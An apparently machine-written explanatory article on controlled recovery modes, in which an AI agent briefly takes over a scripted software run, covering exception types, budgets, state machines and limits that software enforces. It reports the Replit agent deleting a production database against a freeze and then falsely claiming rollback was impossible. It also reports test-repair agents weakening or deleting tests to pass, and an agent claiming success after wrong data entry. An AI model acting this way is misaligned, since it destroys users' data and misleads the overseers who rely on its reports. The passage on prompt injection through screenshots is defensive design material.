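# Controlled recovery modes for AI agents that operate software interfaces

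## Scripted runs on software interfaces and the exceptions that stop them

In a controlled recovery mode, an AI agent takes over an automated run for a few steps, within fixed limits, when the run meets a known, low-risk obstacle. The run is usually scripted, meaning it follows a preset sequence of clicks, keystrokes and readings to operate a program through the same windows and forms an employee would use. Businesses call this practice robotic process automation (RPA), although it involves no physical robot. Typical jobs are copying orders from a spreadsheet into an accounts program or downloading reports from a web portal.

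The direct way to get data from one program into another is through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program offers to other software. A script sends the invoice as a record with named fields and gets back a code for success or failure. But many programs have no API, or none that the organisation may use, so the data has to go through the screen. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) describes healthcare, accounting and public-administration offices that depend on old systems with few programmable interfaces. Staff operate these systems by hand, often over a remote desktop, because replacing them would be costly and disruptive. Web software can also lack a public API. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows as examples. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*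 (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast specialist in Brazil who kept her patients' records on one platform while the laboratory kept their scan reports on another. The two weren't connected, so she logged in to the laboratory's portal, looked up each patient by name and downloaded the reports herself.

RPA suits such places because it sits on top of existing systems and leaves them unaltered. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) calls this working "outside-in". However, the script then depends on a screen that somebody else designed for people to use and can redesign without notice.

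### How a script finds a button

A script can find a button by its position on the screen. The oldest tools did so, recording mouse movements and replaying them, and they failed as soon as a window opened somewhere else. Current RPA products look for the element itself. UiPath's *About Selectors*, from one of the main vendors of RPA software, explains the usual device. A selector is a short stored description of a control and of the windows and panels that contain it. For the box into which a script types a supplier's name, it might look like this:

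```
<wnd app='accounts.exe' title='New invoice' />
<ctrl role='editable text' name='Name' />
```

A selector's top line identifies the program's window, and its bottom line identifies the control. Longer selectors also list the panels in between. During the run, the software searches for an element that matches every attribute, then clicks or types there.

This selector contains no position, so it can still work if the box moves to the other side of the form. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) ran a UiPath script ten times on a web form that rearranges its fields every round, and it finished every run. A new label does break the selector, because no element is called "Name" any more. A new window title also breaks it, and a redesign that puts the box inside a different panel can too. UiPath advises developers to pick attributes with constant values, but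 concedes that its software cannot predict the changes that some web applications make. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes scripts as cheap to run and highly repeatable, but dependent on brittle selectors or fixed assumptions about the state of the program.

A script can also find the right control and still act on another, because a click lands on whatever is on top at that point and a keystroke goes to whatever has keyboard focus. *Computer Use*, an overview from the software developer conference series AI Engineer, gives the example of a dialog that opens just before a script presses the space bar to activate a button on the page. The keypress activates Cancel in the dialog instead. Playwright, a browser automation library, therefore checks before clicking that the target is unique, visible, stable, enabled and able to receive the click. These checks don't establish that the button belongs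 to the right record.

Some faults don't stop the script. The script that Schulz and colleagues built for the laboratory portal looked for the report in the largest frame on the page, which was sometimes the wrong frame and sometimes had not finished loading. Over two rounds, the script collected five documents it should not have. The developers later found the cause in the logs.

### An overnight invoice run

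An invented example will serve from here on. A script enters 400 supplier invoices into an accounts program overnight. For each one it opens a blank form, types the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the amount and the bank details, clicks Save, and waits for a confirmation before it goes on to the next. Nobody is watching. In the course of the night it runs into the following:

- (a) A survey pop-up opens in front of the form and covers the Save button.
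- (b) An update has renamed the field "Name" to "Supplier name".
- (c) The session has expired, and the program shows a login page that asks for a password.
- (d) After a click on Save, a message appears: "Invoice number already exists. Overwrite?"
- (e) The bank details on an invoice differ from those in the supplier's record.

Each of these is an exception, a point at which the screen or the data does not match what the next scripted step requires. The pop-up, the renamed field and the expired session are technical exceptions because the interface differs from the one the script was written for, while the invoice itself is fine. The duplicate number and the changed bank details are business exceptions because the interface works as intended but the case does not fit the rules.

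UiPath makes the same distinction in the documentation for its control software, Orchestrator, where technical exceptions are called application exceptions. Its example is a script that copies phone numbers from an employee database into a finance program. If the finance program freezes, the script cannot find the field and throws an error. A second attempt may well succeed because the program may have unfrozen. If a number is missing a digit, the field rejects it, and retrying won't help until somebody corrects the data.

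In both of those cases the script fails at the same field, so the failure alone does not show which kind of exception occurred. Changed bank details may not cause a failure at all. When the accounts program accepts any well-formed account number, the run stops only if the script's author included a step that compares the invoice with the supplier's record.

### Four possible responses

A run that meets an exception can fail, retry, ask a person, or let an agent act.

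Failing is the simplest option to build. The script for the laboratory portal logs the faulty item for later review and continues with the queue. This is sensible when the fault lies in one item, but it helps little with the renamed field. If the update arrives after invoice 30, the remaining 370 all fail the same way, and the staff find them in the morning.

Retrying works for temporary faults. *The ExceptionHandler Orchestration*, older Microsoft documentation, shows the classic form, which waits to give a brief network problem time to clear, runs the same code again, and calls an error handler after three failed attempts. Orchestrator can retry application exceptions automatically and by default does not retry business exceptions. In the invoice run, though, a plain retry would fix almost nothing. The survey might close by itself, but the field will still have its new name and the login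 page will still require a password.

Retrying a Save is also risky. As AI Engineer points out, a timeout shows only that no confirmation arrived. The program may still have stored the invoice before the connection dropped. A second click then enters it twice or, if the program checks for duplicates, brings up the message in (d). So a business exception can have a technical cause, and the message looks the same either way.

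Asking a person means sending the case to someone at the point where it failed. UiPath's *Maestro user guide* describes this pattern for cases that should be handled manually instead of retried, such as an invoice that fails to post and goes to manual entry. This suits the duplicate number and the bank details, because whether to overwrite and which account to pay depend on facts that are not on the screen. It works poorly for a survey that appears at two in the morning, because the run waits for hours until an employee arrives to close the window.

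The remaining option is to let an agent improvise a way past the obstacle. This idea came only after a long series of more modest remedies.

### From fallback selectors to repair at run time

In 1986 IBM introduced an interface through which a program on a personal computer could read the characters on a mainframe screen and send keystrokes back. Accessibility software later gave automation a better way to identify on-screen controls. From 1997, Microsoft's Active Accessibility exposed the names, types and states of these controls to aids for disabled users, as AI Engineer recounts. In 2009 three MIT researchers presented Sikuli, which let a script find a button by searching the screen for a picture of it.

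Tools that identified controls by their attributes still had to handle attributes that changed, and an early remedy was to loosen the description. UiPath's *Selectors with Wildcards* gives the example of Notepad, a Windows program whose window title changes with the open file. An asterisk in the selector stands for the part that varies. A looser pattern can also match the wrong control: one that accepts any label containing "name" would still work after the change to "Supplier name", but it would also match "Contact name" if the form had that field.

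Another remedy is to write several methods and try them in order. To get a report, the laboratory script first tries to download the file from its address. If that fails, it tries to extract the address with JavaScript, then to fetch the file from the browser's memory, and finally to print the page to PDF. If the session has expired, it can log in again with stored credentials. Fixed fallbacks like these are predictable and use very few resources, but they handle only the failures their author foresaw. A method can run without error and still return the wrong thing, as the wrong-frame fault showed.

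AI was first used here to repair selectors. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes self-healing locators, which detect and repair a broken selector during the run. *Self-heal UI and browser automation actions at execution with AI*, Microsoft's 2024 release plan for the RPA product Power Automate, describes a feature in which an AI model looks for the missing element on the screen and a user confirms the repair. This kind of repair can handle the renamed field but not the survey, where the selector for Save still works but a window is in front of the button. Getting past the survey requires a system that can look at the screen and work out a step that isn't in the script. *CUAAudit* (2026) describes the corresponding shift in research, from handwritten rules to models that take a screenshot and an instruction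 in plain language.

### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so a controlling program runs between them. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at the point 512 pixels from the left and 742 from the top. The program carries out the actions and sends back a screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no further action. OpenAI's *Computer use* sets out this loop in five steps, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, written for developers who use Claude models, describes essentially the same one. Anthropic's sample code also ends the loop after a set number of rounds, ten by default, to limit costs if the agent goes wrong.

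The agent does not rely on a stored description of the renamed field. It receives a picture of a form with a box labelled "Supplier name", infers that the supplier's name goes there, clicks the box and types. When the survey appears, it can look for a cross or a "Not now" button. Průcha and colleagues saw this flexibility when they gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, the form with the shifting fields. The model consistently found the right boxes but did not finish the task, because the application froze after several actions. They recorded only that one run.

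An agent that relies on screenshots makes errors that a script does not. Small text can be illegible in a reduced screenshot, so Anthropic gives the model a zoom action. Drop-down lists and scrollbars can be awkward to operate by mouse. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, and a value displayed in a form may not have been saved. If the page shifts after the screenshot is taken, a click at the old position hits something else. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step.

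An agent can make such an error and still confidently report success. In one test by Reintjes and colleagues, an agent had to add a patient to a dental practice's records. It reported that it had done so and returned plausible details, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

For the routine part of the work, the measurements favour the script. Schulz and colleagues set their laboratory script against an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on the same portal, with the same 69 patients, in two rounds a week apart:

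| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or leave a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and nothing in the study explains the difference. At those speeds, the script would process 400 items in under two hours and the agent would need about 23, so an agent this slow could not finish the invoice run overnight. Průcha and colleagues found a similar gap on a task that involved reading invoices. The script succeeded in ten out of ten runs at 20 seconds a run, and the agent succeeded in six out of ten at 203 seconds a run. The agent's one clear advantage was that its instructions took about 15 minutes to write, compared with roughly four hours for the script.

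Newer models have overtaken the two in these studies, so the error rates are probably out of date. The more serious limit is that neither study tested recovery. The laboratory portal's layout never changed, so Schulz and colleagues measured the drawbacks of using an agent where a script has no trouble, and they acknowledge that they could not assess its adaptability. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* does report a recovery rate, 67% on errors that would have stopped a fixed script. That figure is for the paper's own system in automated website testing, where a failed attempt is much easier to correct than a wrong entry in a company's accounts.

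## What a controlled recovery mode is and how its limits are enforced

A controlled recovery mode lets an agent deal with an obstacle, such as a survey pop-up, but restricts what it can do so that a mistake stays small. The restrictions matter because a bad recovery can do more harm than the original failure. In an accounts program, if a pop-up stops the invoice run, some invoices wait until morning, but if the agent confirms the wrong message to get past an obstacle, the accounts contain an error that nobody knows about.

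More exactly, it is a temporary state of a scripted run in which an agent may act to clear an exception and must then return control to the script or stop. The developer has to settle seven things before the run starts:

| Part | What the developer specifies | Setting for the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Entry trigger | The event that starts the mode | A scripted step fails, or another window covers the control it needs |
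| Permitted exceptions | The kinds of exception the agent may work on | The survey pop-up and nothing else |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do, and where | Click a button that closes the survey |
| Budget | The most attempts, steps and time | Two attempts, five steps and 60 seconds per exception; ten recoveries a night |
| Stop conditions | What ends a recovery at once, whatever remains of the budget | A password field, or a message about overwriting |
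| Log | What the software records at each step | Screenshot, proposed action, decision, result |
| Return to the script | Where the script resumes, and what must hold first | At the failed step, with the form unchanged |

Within these settings the agent still chooses what to do, since nobody has told it how the survey closes. This is bounded autonomy, in which the agent can choose its actions but cannot change the limits on their kind, place, number and time.

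The structure predates AI agents. *SHIELDA* (2025) traces it to the try-catch block, in which a program attempts an instruction and jumps to a prepared handler if the instruction fails, and to early expert systems, which attached a fixed remedy to each condition their designers had foreseen. A recovery mode also leaves the normal task after a failure and returns to it afterward, but the agent works out the steps in between.

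The pattern has no standard name. Notte, which makes browser-automation software, calls it "Agent Fallback" in the title of its documentation. UiPath sells a "Healing Agent", and Microsoft uses the term "self-healing". AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* describes automated recovery, but much of that guidance concerns agents that themselves fail, for instance because the model behind them is unavailable. In *AppAgentX* (2025), which is about smartphone agents, a "fallback strategy" means that the agent abandons one of its stored shortcuts and goes back to choosing basic actions. A buyer can therefore learn little from the name of a product feature about which of the seven parts it has.

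### Five states

A state machine describes a program as a set of states and the rules for moving between them. A recovery mode needs five states. The controller, which is the program that runs between the model and the computer, also holds the rules and the counters.

```
RUN
    do the next scripted step
    if it fails, go to CLASSIFY

CLASSIFY
    if the exception is on the permitted list
       and some budget remains, go to RECOVER
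    otherwise go to STOP

RECOVER
    get the agent's next reply and log it
    if a stop condition holds or the budget is spent, go to STOP
    if the agent reports that it has finished, go to VERIFY
    if the proposed action is not permitted, go to STOP
    carry out the action and stay in RECOVER

VERIFY
    if the obstacle is gone and the form is unchanged,
       go to RUN and repeat the failed step
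    otherwise go to CLASSIFY

STOP
    carry out no further actions and hand the case over
```

In exception (a), the script has filled in an invoice and is about to click Save. It first checks that Save can receive the click, and finds the survey in front. The step fails before the script clicks, so repeating it later cannot enter the invoice twice. In CLASSIFY, the controller compares the front window's title and owner with its permitted list. They match the entry for the survey, so the run enters RECOVER.

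The agent receives a screenshot and is told to close the survey without answering it. It replies with a point on the screen to click. The controller finds that the control at that point is a button labelled "No thanks" inside the survey window, clicks it and logs the step. The next screenshot shows the form, and the agent reports that it has finished. In VERIFY, the controller checks independently that the survey window no longer exists, that the form holds the same supplier, number, date, amount and bank details as before, and that Save can receive a click. The script, rather than the agent, then clicks Save.

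Suppose instead that the agent tries to close the survey but picks the close button on the accounts program's window behind it. That click would close the form and lose the entry. The controller's lookup returns a control outside the survey, so the controller blocks the click and the run stops with the form intact.

VERIFY matters because an agent can satisfy a check without fixing the problem. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that some agents assigned to repair failing software tests got a pass by weakening what a test checked or by deleting the test. The agents could observe whether a test passed but not whether the software behaved correctly, and nothing else in the system could distinguish a real repair from a superficial one. An agent that both closes the survey and decides whether the form is intact could similarly pass the check when the form is not intact.

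### Hard cases

A script that waits three seconds and clicks again is not in a recovery mode, even though it has a trigger, a budget and a point of return, because it repeats the same action instead of choosing what to do next. If the failed step is safe to repeat, a blind retry can make sense before a recovery because it takes very little time or computation.

Self-healing in Power Automate is a borderline case, but it counts as a very narrow recovery mode. In the version that Microsoft documents, the failed action can retry automatically with the element that the AI picks, so the model chooses the target but not the kind of action. Its logging is weak. The Power Automate portal does not currently show the details of a self-healing step, and a developer who wants them may have to change a registry setting and read files on the machine that ran the automation. Microsoft also warns that the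 feature might pick an unintended element. If it mistook "Contact name" for the renamed field in exception (b), the run could continue with the supplier's name in the wrong box, and anyone reading the log in the morning would have little reason to check.

An agent that only suggests a repair is not in a recovery mode, because it changes nothing in the run. UiPath's Healing Agent can recommend repairs or make them, depending on its settings. According to UiPath's *Default settings*, new processes on UiPath's Enterprise plan start with the Healing Agent switched on but limited to recommendations. UiPath's *Governance* describes separate administrator switches for recommendations and self-healing, and the second works only if the first is on. A developer can also set an individual step to "Recommendation only". With that setting, a run that encounters the renamed field goes from CLASSIFY straight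 to STOP. The employee who opens the case in the morning finds a proposed selector attached, but the 370 invoices are still waiting to be processed.

At the other extreme, an agent may replan the whole task after one failure, which amounts to full autonomous control. For example, after finding a button covered, it might conclude that the form is unreliable and import the remaining invoices from a spreadsheet. Even if this works, the agent uses actions that nobody permitted for this exception, far exceeds its budget and leaves no scripted step to return to.

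Notte's product falls between these cases, depending on how many scripted actions the developer wraps in a block. The developer also describes the goal of those actions in a sentence. If one action fails, an agent takes over to achieve the goal, and Notte then skips the block's remaining actions. The agent replaces the script if the block covers an entire checkout, but if it covers only a single click, the script resumes right afterwards, which makes this a recovery mode in the sense used here. Notte recommends small blocks and calls a whole checkout too complex for the feature.

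*AutoRPA* (2026) uses a takeover to repair a script during development, not during an overnight run. Its "hybrid repair" runs a newly generated script on tasks it has seen before. When the script fails, one agent finishes the task from that point, and another rewrites the script using the record of both the script's attempt and the first agent's work. This approach is better for the renamed field, because correcting one line of the script prevents hundreds of recoveries during the run.

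### Instructions and enforced limits

A developer can put any of the limits in the agent's prompt, such as instructions to close only the survey, leave the form alone and give up after five steps. The model will usually comply, but if it proposes an action that breaks a limit, nothing in the computer prevents it. When a limit is enforced, the controller, the operating system or the accounts program blocks the click, regardless of the prompt or how the model interpreted it.

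The best-known case of a limit that existed only as written instructions is a database deletion in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code for users. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. Instructions in the project file replit.md also prohibited changes without explicit permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which cites Lemkin's screenshots. When the database appeared empty, the agent ran a database command anyway, deleting the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. He recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reports.

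The deletion can be explained without the agent's claim that it "panicked", which much of the coverage repeated. A model's account of why it did something is poor evidence. SaaStr writes that development and production shared a single database, that the agent had direct access to it, and that nobody could have enforced a freeze on Replit as it then was. The freeze therefore depended on the model choosing correctly every time. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames the deletion on it. She accepts such instructions as guidance but objects to relying on them when a rule is precise enough for software to enforce, as "do not write to this database" is.

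Replit responded by no longer letting the model decide whether to change production data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit says the agent now cannot modify the production database and views live data through a read-only copy. If the agent deletes a table in the development database, publishing the app can still delete it in production, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

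Developers still commonly put rules in prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in deployed products and found that 5 of them depend on the model's own compliance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) objects that a prompt makes some actions less likely but blocks none. It adds that a policy checker the agent has to call itself is also voluntary, because the agent can skip the call. Enforcement requires every action to pass through the checker before it reaches the computer, which is why the controller in the state machine sits between the agent and the computer.

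In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested the use of code to enforce rules on a simulated airline service desk. The agent received the airline's rules as text, but its booking tools would carry out any well-formed command, including forbidden ones. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. The researchers then added four gates, short programs that check each proposed change against the current booking and reject it if it breaks a rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain.

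GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, which rejected something in 43 of 250 trials. The size of the gain is uncertain because that part of the experiment had only five trials per task and was not repeated. Newer models may attempt fewer forbidden changes, but any model is unlikely to attempt none, and the gates add little overhead.

### What the agent may do

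Those gates could easily forbid specific actions because the airline agent issued named commands, such as one to cancel a reservation. A computer-use agent instead sends a click at a point on the screen. The same kind of click can close a survey, save an invoice or delete a supplier, so a rule that permits clicking and forbids typing blocks very little.

The controller therefore has to identify the control at the point of a click before it can apply a rule. It can often use the same accessibility information that selectors use. For the survey, a useful rule would allow only clicks on buttons in the survey window labelled "Close", "Not now" or "No thanks". The rule can also block all keystrokes, because the survey requires none. If a program exposes no accessibility information, as often happens over a remote desktop that delivers only a picture, the controller cannot tell Close from Save.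 It is then safer to have no recovery mode for that program than to have one without this limit.

UiPath lets administrators restrict how its Healing Agent handles unexpected pop-ups. The company gives the example of a security warning that the agent should not dismiss.

Such rules can also be wrong. One of the gates that Reddy and colleagues built accounted for nearly all of the improvement and was right every time it fired, but another was right in only 5% of its rejections. Their gates also fail open, so if a gate crashes, the change goes through. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a crash would otherwise distort the score. In the invoice run, a gate crash should stop the run, since stopping loses a few hours and an unchecked click may do much more damage.

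A rule about single actions also misses harm that comes from several actions together. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this happened at Replit, where each operation was plausible on its own but no user had authorised their combined effect. On a smaller scale, an agent in the invoice run could click Back once to leave a help page it had opened by mistake, then click it again and leave the form, discarding the entry. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes that only a check made during the run, with access to the earlier steps, can enforce a rule that depends on them. A short step budget reduces the problem because five steps allow fewer harmful combinations than fifty.

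### Which applications and sites it may use

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, includes a computer-use tool that can operate on any website or application by default. A developer can turn on access control and list the permitted websites and applications. According to Microsoft's documentation, the model can still open unlisted ones but cannot act on them. In Microsoft's example, an agent limited to microsoft.com and the Edge browser can still open Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing fails.

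Opening a page can do harm before the agent clicks on anything. A web address can carry data, so a search for a supplier's name and account number would disclose both. The page also appears in the next screenshot, where text planted by an attacker may steer the model, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft lists screenshots and web pages among the places where such commands can hide.

The documentation describes a preview version. According to a notice that itelio reproduces, Microsoft has since made the feature generally available, so its behaviour may have changed. Microsoft also recommends limits outside the tool, including browser policies that allow only vetted websites and Windows controls over which programs may start. A browser policy can prevent the page from opening. For the invoice run, the list of allowed sites and programs is short, because closing a survey requires none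 beyond the one already on the screen.

UiPath's policy settings likewise include a list of applications and web addresses that the Healing Agent is allowed or forbidden to work on. Such lists are coarse. They can keep the agent out of the company's email, but an agent that needs the invoice form must be allowed into the accounting program, which also contains the payment screen.

### An account with few permissions

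The accounts program can enforce a limit itself, through the permissions of the user account the run uses. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving an account only the rights its job requires. If the invoice account can enter invoices but cannot delete suppliers, change bank details or release payments, an agent that reaches those screens gets an error message. This limit holds even if the controller has a bug. Microsoft recommends such accounts for computer use, along with a dedicated machine.

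The way an agent is set up can undo limits on its access. By default, Copilot Studio logs in with the credentials of the agent's builder, and Microsoft warns that anyone the builder shares the agent with can then act on the configured machine with the builder's access.

The agent takes over in the middle of the script's session and inherits the script's permissions. The script must be able to save invoices, so the agent can too, even though closing a survey requires no permissions. Logging out to give the agent a separate account may discard the half-filled form that the recovery was supposed to preserve. The shared account can therefore exclude only permissions that neither the script nor the agent needs, and the controller's rules about actions must keep the agent from using Save.

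### Attempts, steps and seconds

An agent that makes no progress may keep going. Microsoft's documentation lists loops and stuck states among the known limitations of its computer-use tool, and puts success at about 80% on web tasks and about 35% on desktop applications. These undated vendor figures are for whole tasks, and newer models probably do better. Still, runs that rely on recovery in desktop programs will probably exhaust their budgets fairly often.

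The controller needs caps on steps, time and attempts because each catches a failure that the others miss. The step cap ends a recovery in which the agent keeps clicking without making progress. The time cap ends one in which the application freezes during a step and no reply arrives. The attempt cap stops an agent that reports success each time, after two clicks and ten seconds, while the survey is still there.

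The controller should keep the counters that enforce the recovery limits. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to scripts that run engineering simulations, such as the load on a beam. When a simulation fails, a model can read the error log and rewrite the script, but a separate program holds the retry budget and decides when to stop. The paper compares three policies on 50 simple tasks with three runs each. The share of runs that produced a result was 69.3% without recovery, 77.3% with one round of fixed repair rules, and 92.7% with the model.

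Some of that last gain may come from the budget, because the model had up to four attempts and the rules had only two. Unusually, the program also used this budget to force the model to continue, for up to three more rounds, if it tried to stop after a failed simulation. That makes sense for a simulation, which the computer can rerun without consequences. In an accounts program, an agent should be able to stop, because its decision to stop may be the only sign that something is wrong.

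A cap on each recovery does not limit the number of recoveries in a night. If the survey returns after every invoice, the agent could recover correctly 400 times, each time within its limit. AWS lists retries without an automatic cutoff as a common mistake in agent systems and suggests thresholds for the whole service, such as a cutoff when half of all calls within a minute fail. Notte advises developers to track how often the agent has to step in, and to update the selectors or improve the page if it does so often. The cap of ten recoveries a night in the table above serves the same purpose.

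### Why short recoveries help

A simple calculation supports a tight cap on steps. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a single step right, and suppose that this chance is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The chance that all of *N* steps are right is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^N$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes three steps without error 97% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where the chance falls below one half. If the agent gets each step right only 90% of the time, it still completes three steps 73% of the time but practically never completes 100.

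Much here depends on the assumption that the steps are independent, and there are reasons to doubt it in both directions. One error can make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. This may be partly because some edits are harder than others, and failures are more likely on the harder ones. But the paper also cites an experiment in which a model's later answers got worse after wrong outputs were placed in its history.

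Other results are better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chained up to 20 dependent tasks. GPT-5.5 solved individual tasks 94.9% of the time, so it would complete about 35% of full chains if the tasks were independent, but it completed 72.7%. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the difference partly to chain grading that skips some intermediate checks, and partly to the agent performing better than the formula allows, for example by correcting earlier mistakes.

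The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need for it. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord withdrew the proposal in 2026 because newer analyses suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on.

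But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such data cannot settle the matter. Suppose that the agent never fails on half of all tasks, while on the other half it has a one-in-ten chance of failing at each step. After many steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk falls even though no task has become safer. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task. For now, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It adds that the pattern that seems to replace this baseline is no more favorable, since runs tend to go either well or badly wrong and researchers cannot yet predict which.

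In a recovery mode, dependence on earlier errors matters most on the second attempt, when the agent's history contains its own mistake. On the first attempt its history is clean, because the earlier failure was the script's. This is a reason to allow few attempts, and perhaps to start the second one afresh, with a new screenshot and no record of the first.

The risk of error also adds up over a night of short recoveries. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only 40% for thirty recoveries of three steps each, compared with 74% for ten. VERIFY should catch many of the errors, but not those that leave the form looking correct. If an eleventh survey appears in one night, someone should probably also add a line to the script to close it.

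## Which exceptions count as known and low-risk

An exception belongs on a recovery mode's permitted list only if it is known and low-risk. It is known if the developer has already tested a response to it and the controller can recognise it by a signature, which is a set of features that software can check. For the survey pop-up, the signature could be the window's title, the program that owns it and the labels on its buttons. "Something is covering Save" is too broad to be a signature, because a security warning can also cover Save.

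Whether an exception is low-risk depends partly on the response. The run must be able to return to its earlier state, or lose only something that nobody wants back. The response must have no effect outside the program, such as sending an email, making a payment or submitting a tax form. Software must be able to check the result without relying on the agent's report. Closing a survey meets all these conditions, but answering it sends the answers to another company, and nobody can take them back.

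An exception can be known without being low-risk. The message "Invoice number already exists. Overwrite?" always has the same wording, and a developer could run a hundred tests and find that clicking Yes clears it every time, but each click would also replace a stored invoice.

An exception can be low-risk but unknown. Suppose an update adds a "What's new" tour that opens over the form. Closing the tour would almost certainly do no harm, but the controller has no entry for it, and nobody has tested whether the Escape key closes only the tour or the form as well. The run should stop, and an employee can add the tour to the controller's list the next day.

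The five exceptions in the invoice run sort like this:

| Exception | Known | Low-risk | What the run should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Survey pop-up | Yes | Yes | Recover |
| (b) Renamed field | Not until someone has tested the new label | Only before Save, and only if a check can identify the right box | Stop |
| (c) Login page | Yes | No, the agent would have to enter a password | Stop |
| (d) Duplicate invoice number | Yes | No, overwriting destroys a record | Stop |
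| (e) Changed bank details | No, the right response differs from case to case | No, money may go to the wrong account | Stop |

The renamed field is the hardest exception to classify. The agent can clear a wrong entry only until the script clicks Save, which puts the mistake in the accounts. The controller would have to confirm before then that the supplier's name is in the right box, and reading the text back from the box the agent chose only confirms that the agent typed it correctly. A better test is to enter one invoice in a test copy of the program, save it, and check the supplier field of the stored record. Once that test passes, the new label is known, but the developer may as well correct the selector at that point, so the field stays off the list here.

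### When a retry enters an invoice twice

Most failed steps are harmless to repeat. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a checkbox to "on" is idempotent, but clicking it is not, because a second click reverses the first. Saving a new invoice is also risky to repeat, because each Save may create another record.

If the agent clicks Save and no confirmation appears within 30 seconds, the program may have stored the invoice, the server may still be processing it, or the click may never have reached the server. The screen doesn't show which. Clicking again is correct only if the first click never reached the server. Otherwise the company may pay the supplier twice.

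The risk of a retry also depends on how much the software repeats. Repeating only the wait for the confirmation takes another 30 seconds and can't save the invoice again, but repeating the click as well may save it again. Microsoft's Power Automate lets developers group actions into a block and, after an error, continue from the beginning of the block. This is convenient when the block only reads data. But if the block contains the whole invoice form, an error while waiting for the confirmation makes the script fill in and save a second form.

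Before repeating the Save, the script should search the accounts program for the supplier and invoice number. If it finds a record with the same date, amount and bank details, the first Save worked and the script can go on to the next invoice. If it finds nothing, it should wait and search again, because the server may not have finished. Even then, the first Save could complete just after the second search, and repeating it would create a duplicate. Only the accounts program can prevent this, by refusing a second invoice with the same supplier and number.

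The program in the example offers to overwrite the existing record instead. If the message in (d) follows a timeout, that record is probably the one the script just created, but it could be an older invoice that the supplier numbered wrongly. The same search shows which it is. If every field matches, the script can cancel and move on without an agent; otherwise, a person has to decide.

### What UiPath's Healing Agent may repair

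Commercial products draw the boundary in other places. UiPath's Healing Agent covers a wide range of failures, some with AI and some with fixed rules. UiPath's *Recovery strategies* describes these repairs:

| Cause of the failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| An element's attributes have changed | Generate a new selector and compare it with the original |
| The page loads slowly | Wait longer before acting |
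| The layout has shifted | Allow a different position relative to the anchor, a nearby element that helps to locate the target |
| The title of a browser window has changed | Ignore capital letters, or accept a title that starts with or contains part of the old one |
| A label has new wording | Find a label with the same meaning |
| The selector no longer finds the element | Use a plain-language description from design time, or search for a stored picture of the element |
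| A pop-up covers the target | Close it if it belongs to the automated application; otherwise minimise it and try again |

These repairs differ a good deal in risk. Waiting changes nothing in the application, and anyone can restore a minimised window. Matching window titles more loosely can be riskier. If a bookkeeper has "Invoices – North" and "Invoices – South" open for two companies, a repair that accepts any title containing "Invoices" matches both.

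Matching labels by meaning works well in UiPath's example, where an update changes "Name" and "Surname" to "First name" and "Last name", because it is clear which new label replaces which old one. The match is less clear on the invoice form, where "Name" could have become "Supplier name" or, if the updated form has both boxes, "Contact name".

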